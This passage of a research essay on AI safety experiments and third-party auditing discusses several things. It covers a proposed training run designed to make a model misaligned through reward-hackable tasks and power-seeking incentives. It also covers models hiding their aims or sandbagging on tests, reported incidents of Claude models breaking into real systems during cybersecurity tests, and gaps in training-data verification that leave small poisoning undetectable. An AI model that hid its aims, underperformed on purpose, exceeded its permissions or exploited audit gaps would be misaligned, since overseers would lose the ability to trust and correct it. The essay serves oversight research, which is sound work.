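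Talkie also shows how a subject removed from pretraining data can return later in training. Its developers used material from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias to train it to follow instructions, but then used a language model to judge its answers during RL. A judge trained on modern text can introduce modern ideas. A team that filters out text about AI misalignment would have to check every AI-written example and every automated grader in its post-training.

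This experiment won't be ready for a large run until someone has tried removing AI text at more than one small model size.

### Training in conditions that may produce misalignment

Greenblatt's most ambitious proposal is to take a developer's actual training process and adjust every part that can vary in the way that seems most likely to produce misalignment. The developer would leave out alignment training and devote much of RL to tasks that the model can pass by sophisticated cheating. Other tasks would reward gaining power over a long period or ignoring instructions. The developer would also make the model more aware of its situation, but would not directly train it to misbehave. Greenblatt wants this done as close to frontier scale as possible, though smaller versions could also be interesting.

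Most of these changes affect post-training, so the two arms can share a base model. If RL took as many operations as pretraining Nemotron 3 Super, each arm would cost about $10 million. At the scale of Grok 4, one arm might cost more than a billion dollars. The best version of the experiment would also need a large and varied set of new RL tasks, which could take a lot of staff time to write.

If the model became seriously misaligned, developers would know that plausible training conditions can cause this, and they could test their monitoring on a realistic example. They would need more runs to find out which conditions mattered, since this run changed many things at once. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because a model that knows more about its situation can more easily recognise a test and might only be hiding its aims. Good behaviour would therefore be reassuring only to the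 extent that the tests can detect hidden misalignment.

Greenblatt also proposes the opposite extreme, training against every available sign of misalignment, possibly including the safety tests themselves. Critics object that this would leave no way to measure the result. Greenblatt accepts that the model's alignment would be uncertain but thinks comparing it with an ordinary model would still be informative. Keeping a few tests out of training would partly address the objection.

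Of the four candidates, the misalignment run would produce the most hazardous model, since it would combine strong abilities with aims that nobody chose. The experiment also depends on a developer's private training process, so only a developer could run the full version. The developer should start with a small model and increase the size only after its isolation measures have held.

### A model trained without talk of consciousness

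Many language models have learned to discuss their own experience, or to deny having any. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that if a model was trained to claim or deny being conscious, its statements about this are not evidence either way. The paper also found that fine-tuned models lost most of their trained self-descriptions when researchers removed the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant.

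Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested training a model on no text about consciousness and seeing whether it still reports inner experience. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests that WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, could be used for this test. But Wikipedia has long articles about consciousness, so the test would not be clean.

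A post on the forum LessWrong, *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, proposes training a trillion-parameter model with the same design as Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An independent tester would try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter. The post estimates $3 million to $30 million for computing and about $1 million for preparing the corpus. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, training at that scale costs about $4.2 million per model, assuming 40% utilisation. The experiment also needs two comparison models, one trained on the unfiltered corpus and one on a corpus that lacks some other hard-to-define concept, such as love.

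The proposers chose this size because Anima Labs, a group that studies the mental phenomena of language models, thinks interesting introspection requires at least 70 billion parameters. One commenter expects useful results at about 30 billion. Another is already training models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and has spent about a month on the filters because catching everything is difficult.

The proposers hope to explain why, in earlier research, a model claimed to be conscious when researchers turned down its internal features for deception and denied being conscious when they turned those features up. The model may believe that it is conscious and treat the denial as a lie, or it may have learned from its corpus that almost anything that writes is conscious. A model trained on a filtered corpus might help to separate these explanations.

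But a properly filtered model would not have learned what "conscious" means. The commenter with the smaller models therefore plans to avoid specialised terms and ask about peculiar human intuitions, such as the idea that a mind could exist apart from its body. Filtering is also difficult because fiction is full of characters who wonder, remember and want things. Removing all such passages would change the model greatly, but leaving them in might let it reconstruct the concept. A positive result could just mean that the concept is easy to reconstruct, and a negative result could just mean that the model lacked the words.

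The model without love would be a useful control, and one commenter sensibly suggests running it first. If both concepts came back equally easily, we would learn something about how models learn concepts but little about experience. The proposers argue that the answer matters for the welfare of AI systems, but they don't identify anyone who would treat a model differently because of it. They invite people to say in advance which result would change their minds, and they should collect those answers before spending $13 million.

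### How other sciences ration their machines

Astronomers face a much worse shortage than most computing projects. For the James Webb Space Telescope's next year of observations, the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which selects them, received 3,639 proposals asking for 18 times the available hours, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*.

*JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes the previous round, in which 254 of 2,855 eligible proposals succeeded. Senior committees reviewed projects of more than 130 hours, and specialist panels ranked the small and medium ones. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal. Before STScI introduced that rule, reviewers spent around half their time discussing the team and its abilities, according to STScI's *Call for White Papers*. After selection, staff check that each chosen observation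 is feasible and does not repeat an earlier one.

Particle physicists use more detailed verdicts. At Jefferson Lab, an American accelerator laboratory, a committee can approve a proposal, approve it with conditions, defer it or reject it, and it grades approved experiments by secret vote. *PAC 54 Closeout* (Di Nezza, 2026) describes a request for 28.3 days of beam time to look for evidence of close groups of three particles inside atomic nuclei. The committee called the proposal high-risk and high-gain, and noted that comparing only carbon with helium would still be a meaningful test and take about half the time.

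An experiment that Jefferson Lab has approved but not scheduled must also return to the committee every four or five years, according to UConn's *SBS Semi-Inclusive Deep Inelastic Scattering Experiment E12-09-018 Re-Approved* (2026), and it loses its approval if it no longer seems worthwhile. CERN assigns a team of referees to each proposal and approved experiment, and formally reviews approved experiments every year, according to its *SPSC Review Procedure*. CERN's committee considers the physics and whether an accelerator is free, but a separate Research Board makes the decision, according to *PS & SPS Experiments Committee (SPSC)*.

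INCITE is the closest precedent for allocating a large training run. It awards up to 60% of the time on the Department of Energy's Frontier and Aurora supercomputers. Applicants have to show that their work could have a large impact and that they cannot do it anywhere else. Scientists judge the merit, and staff at the computing centres judge whether the team and its software are ready. INCITE (2026) asks reviewers how likely a project is to make high-impact advances by using a large allocation. Berrill and colleagues report that 75 of 142 proposals succeeded for 2026, although reviewers considered 88% worthy of support.

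The median award on Frontier was 700,000 node-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is slightly less than the compute needed to train one model the size of Nemotron 3 Super. According to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, INCITE expects awards for 2027 of up to 2 million node-hours, enough to train a pair of such models, and will consider larger requests if applicants justify them. Researchers outside the US can apply, including British safety groups that cannot use NAIRR. Teams can request a little computing time in advance to measure how fast their software runs.

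### Which rules would carry over

A panel that awards training runs could assess scientific merit and technical readiness separately, as INCITE does. It could judge the idea without knowing who proposed it, as STScI does, and look at the team only afterwards. Keeping the team anonymous throughout would be a mistake, because an inexperienced team could waste the whole allocation.

Conditional approval would suit these experiments well. A panel could approve the large twin models only if a scaling ladder first leaves the answer uncertain. Jefferson Lab's repeat reviews would also be useful, but four years is far too long in such a fast-changing field. Six months would be more reasonable.

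The Webb telescope's rule against duplication needs the most adjustment. Astronomers rightly avoid observing the same object twice for the same purpose, but a safety panel should pay for repeat training runs with new seeds. The panel should normally require teams to release their models, but keep hazardous ones private. In the last completed round, 28% of Webb's awarded hours produced data that anyone could use immediately.

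None of these programmes requires applicants to name a decision that the result could change. Such a requirement would be bad for curiosity-driven science, but it is the most important one to add for expensive safety research. An applicant could state what a developer would do after each possible result and attach the developer's written agreement. A safety programme would have to allow this attachment, unlike INCITE, which accepts no letters of support.

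### One large run or many medium ones?

With the compute used to train Grok 4, researchers could pretrain about 280 models the size of Nemotron 3 Super. That is enough for 46 experiments with two arms and three seeds per arm, which could test many more ideas than one run of Grok 4's size and measure how much results vary by chance.

In the invented example, the case for medium runs looks overwhelming. If a medium experiment costs 1 instead of 10 and correctly predicts the result at frontier scale 80% of the time, it is worth 6.4. Ten of them, on ten equally promising ideas, are worth 64, while one perfectly accurate large run at the same total price is worth 18.

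But the 80% is a guess, and the case for ten medium runs depends on it. If medium runs predict the frontier result only 69% of the time, all ten are useless. More seeds would not help, because they correct for chance, not for differences between medium and large models. If a behaviour appears only in the most capable models, every medium run will fail to show it, much as Minder and colleagues' smaller models barely showed the benefit of early comments.

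Astronomers haven't settled which projects justify very large allocations of telescope time either. In the last completed round, projects of more than 130 hours received 18% of Webb's observing time. In 2026 the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) asked for ideas that would need more than the 300 hours or so that its committees normally grant, and it also invited papers arguing against such programmes.

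Medium runs should usually come first, because they can make the large one unnecessary. The Manifund applicants' exploratory first stage takes about 23,500 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of their total. Some public programmes make this harder. INCITE normally expects projects to use at least a fifth of a machine. It accepts sets of separate runs that would take too long elsewhere, but probably not those a smaller computer could finish in reasonable time.

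A sensible next step for filtering would be to train a series of models that extends well past 7 billion parameters, with several seeds at each size. If the filtered models clearly began to recover the missing subject, that would warn developers without a larger run. If the effect of filtering stopped growing but did not reverse, the result at frontier scale would be hard to predict, and a large matched pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered, would be most valuable.

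## Can a developer's safety claims be checked without outside pretraining?

Most safety claims can be checked without a new pretraining run. To check what a model does, what data went into it or how it was trained, an auditor needs access to the model and the developer's records. Only a claim about cause, such as "our filter made the model safer", requires a second model for comparison, and the developer can train that model while an auditor watches. In practice, reviewers have often had to rely on the developer's own documents, and current rules give them little right to further access.

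### Which evidence settles which claim

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Comparison model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "The model can't help anyone make a pathogen" | Tests of the model, including after fine-tuning | No |
| Data | "We removed text about biological threats" | A search of the corpus, and proof that the model trained on that corpus | No |
| Process | "We never trained on our own safety tests" | Logs, checkpoints and short repeats of the training | No |
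| Cause | "Our filter made the model safer" | A matched model trained without the filter | Yes |

For many decisions, the cause doesn't matter. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model needs to know whether the model can help with a biological attack. If it can't, the regulator doesn't need to know whether that is because of the filter or a generally poor grasp of biology. The cause does matter to a developer that wants to use the filter again, and to anyone judging a property that tests may miss.

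Hidden misalignment is such a property, and developers do use causal arguments about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the particular processes behind the current models, and an alignment assessment. The assessment is evidence about behaviour, but the argument from adversarial training is causal because it depends on what happened when the company trained models differently.

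Outside testers hired by developers mostly examine behaviour. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, lists outside tests of hacking ability, cheating on tasks and resistance to attacks. Anyone can repeat such tests on an open-weight model, but the published parameters do not show what data the model was trained on.

### Following one claim through every check

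Suppose a developer says it removed material about biological threats from its corpus. The cheapest check is to test the finished model's knowledge of the subject. A high score would suggest that the filter missed a lot. A low score is consistent with the claim, but the model could also score low because it is weak, because post-training taught it to refuse, or because it recognises the test and deliberately answers badly.

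Fine-tuning rules out some of these explanations. Training on harmless text can undo a post-training safeguard, but *Deep Ignorance* found that it can't supply missing knowledge. Repeating that study's main attack, which trains the model on 305 million tokens of the kind of paper the filter removed, would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars, even for a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super. The auditor would then have to judge whether the knowledge came back suspiciously fast, and could compare the result only with earlier matched models, which were much smaller.

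The most direct check is to examine the training corpus. If a share *f* of the documents is about biological threats, a random sample needs roughly 3/*f* documents to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of web documents, so an auditor applying the same filter to random documents from an unfiltered corpus would probably find a match within 35. Sampling is much less practical when only a few documents are left over. If 250 remained among 25 billion, the auditor would have to read about 300 million for the same 95% chance of finding one. Searching the whole corpus with the auditor's own list of terms makes more sense, and it takes very little compute compared with training.

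No filter removes everything, so a developer that claims to have removed text on a subject should state how much remains, such as fewer than one relevant document in a million. The claim also has to cover later training stages, where extra documents or synthetic data can reintroduce the subject.

The auditor still needs logs and checkpoints to tell whether the developer trained the model on this corpus or on another one. If they match the corpus, the claim about removal is settled without anyone pretraining a second model.

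If the developer also claims that the filter made the model safer, the auditor needs a matched model trained on unfiltered text. For a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super, this costs another $2.5 million. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the training, but does have to confirm that the two runs differed only in the filter and that the developer didn't train several controls and report the one that made the filter look best. If test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the worst of five controls will score on average 2.3 points below a typical one, so reporting only that control would make a useless filter appear to work.

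### Proving what a model trained on

Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters they were working on. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a training run it had declared. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to check the declaration itself. In outline:

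1. The developer commits to its code, the order of its data and its random seed by handing over a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The protocol stops the developer from trying many seeds and keeping a convenient one.
2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and commits to those too.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints, trains from the first checkpoint of each on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
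4. The verifier also measures the loss on the declared data. A model briefly remembers text it has just seen, so the loss on that text should be unusually low. If it isn't, the developer may have listed data that it didn't use.

The cost depends on how much training the verifier repeats. If the developer faked *m* segments and the verifier re-runs a randomly chosen share *s* of all segments, then

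chance of catching the developer ≈ 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer faked 50 of them, re-running 6% of the training gives a 95% chance of including at least one faked segment. That would cost about $150,000 for a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super and $42 million for Grok 4. If the developer saved checkpoints ten times as often, the same run would have 10,000 segments, 500 of them faked, and re-running 0.6% would be enough. This would require more storage, since each checkpoint takes over a terabyte for a model that size. Measuring the loss takes less compute than retraining because the model only has to make predictions. Doing so on 1% of the training tokens at two checkpoints takes about 0.7% of the training compute.

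These checks work well against large deceptions but poorly against small ones. A secret addition of 305 million tokens would fill only about 1% of one segment in a 25-trillion-token run. A verifier who re-runs 6% of the segments has a 6% chance of including that segment, and might not notice the addition even then. Choi and colleagues left detecting such small additions as an open problem. This is a serious gap for poisoning, which takes only a few hundred documents. It matters less for the biology claim, because a developer is more likely to have used a careless filter than to have deliberately put dangerous papers back in.

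Repeating a training run on a different type of chip also gives slightly different parameters, because chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The verifier has to accept small differences, so a dishonest developer can try to make changes small enough to pass. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences by training at higher precision, rounding the results and recording the doubtful rounding decisions. This gave identical models on three types of Nvidia chip, though the largest model tested had only 117 million parameters.

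Verifiers must see the training data, which developers regard as a trade secret. Cryptographers have developed proofs that reveal nothing about the data, but these are far too slow for language models. Kaizen, a system Abbaszadeh and colleagues described in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image network. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as *Hubble*'s longest would take nearly seven years, even if the steps were no larger. Letting the verifier work on the developer's premises is more realistic.

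RL requires more record-keeping. Reflection's RL run for Beam produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. To repeat a segment, an auditor would need the original tasks, the attempts and their scores. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such a protocol on a frontier-scale run, with or without RL.

### What reviewers have seen in practice

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times, with varying access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of another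 Anthropic report, on AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither.

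The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to report a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

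Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report to work from, so they could check whether its argument was coherent but not whether its statements about training were true. They based their conclusion mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, a reason that will no longer apply as models improve. Developers will then need better evidence about alignment, including about how training produces or prevents misalignment.

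The next reviews had much better access. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data with METR for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

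Anthropic was also less certain in the private report than in the public one. It had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic acknowledged there that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

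Giving the reviewer more access didn't give the public more evidence. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to take its word. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason to let more than one team see it.

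Preparing for an outside review can expose a developer's mistakes before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for METR then found a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

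### What access do the rules require?

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP falls in this group. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must give the evaluators adequate access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. They also send the European Commission's AI Office a report describing the model's training method and data in general terms.

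So the code gives outsiders a way to check behaviour, but for claims about data and process they must rely largely on the developer's written account. The Act goes further by allowing the Commission to evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the model, including its source code. These powers could support a real audit of training, but a safety group cannot invoke them, and they do not clearly allow anyone to order a comparison run.

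American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and say how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to give assessors access. In an essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would go beyond the California and New York laws by requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

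### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Assessing training would let them check the company's claims about its processes, and do so earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that testing a model just before release does not address theft of the model or misbehaviour during training and internal use.

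Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices by mid-October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings. It can still require them to redact some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) cites compute and training details as examples of what the company can't publish. An auditor needs those details to check claims about data and process, so the public would get the auditor's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

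Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making this arrangement law. Embedded evaluators are one of the essay's five principles, alongside mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of frontier development in general. Amodei does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, so a company that passed its audits could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) notes this with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

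*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the evaluators arrived, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties would generally disqualify an auditor. The criticism about authority is the most persuasive, and a law could fix that problem. Staffing would be harder to fix, since six people can't check a corpus of trillions of tokens, a frontier training run and hundreds of millions of transcripts without relying heavily on the company's own tools.

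### Accounting for the compute

Even a perfect audit of one declared run would not reveal runs that a company has not declared. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to find those, though its main aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from making models more capable. A company would log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours it used. Entries for research jobs would also identify the owner, code and datasets. The company would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and capability research, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them.

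The log is more useful than the totals for checking safety claims. An auditor could search it for a second control model, or for fine-tuning on data that the developer said it had never used. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from research that does not make models more capable, with bigger projects more likely to be included. A project that used 2% of the compute for such research would have a 45% chance of appearing in any one sample, and an 84% chance of appearing in at least one of three. Outsiders could then ask about large safety experiments whose results the developer had never published.

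Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, which is still large for safety audits. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, that would have been about 100,000 H100s for OpenAI at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips could pretrain a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super in half a day. The accounts could reveal a hidden run at the scale of Grok 4, which would occupy all of those chips for nearly five months, but not a hidden control model of moderate size. In the version on the AI Futures Project blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

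### The case for pretraining independently

The best argument for outside pretraining is that an auditor can only verify experiments the developer has run. As models become better at recognising tests, claims about alignment will depend more on comparisons between training processes. At present the developer chooses those comparisons, including the question, the design and the number of seeds. An auditor could have confirmed every step of OpenAI's midtraining experiment, for example, without supplying the control arm it lacked. When the developer also redacts the evidence, other scientists cannot check the auditor's interpretation.

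Outside pretraining runs have also produced baselines that auditors need. *Deep Ignorance* used matched models to compare how fine-tuning affects a model that never learned a subject and one that only suppresses what it learned. People who have trained models themselves are also more likely to notice when something is wrong in a training log.

An outside pretraining run is a poor test of a specific developer's claim. It would use different data, a different training recipe and far less compute, so failing to reproduce the developer's result would prove little. A fair test would require the developer to hand over its corpus and training settings. An auditor with that much access could instead watch the developer train the comparison model, and would learn more because that model would match the one in question. Independent pretraining is better suited to testing whether a method works in general.

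This reply doesn't settle who chooses the comparison. A rule could let the auditor, rather than the company, specify one matched pair of models for each major training run. If each model used a hundredth of the main run's compute, the pair would add 2% to the run's cost. For Grok 4, that would be about $14 million, and each model would use nearly three times as much compute as Nemotron 3 Super's pretraining. The pair could still miss an effect that appears or reverses only at full scale. Neither the EU code nor the California law gives auditors the right to specify such a pair.
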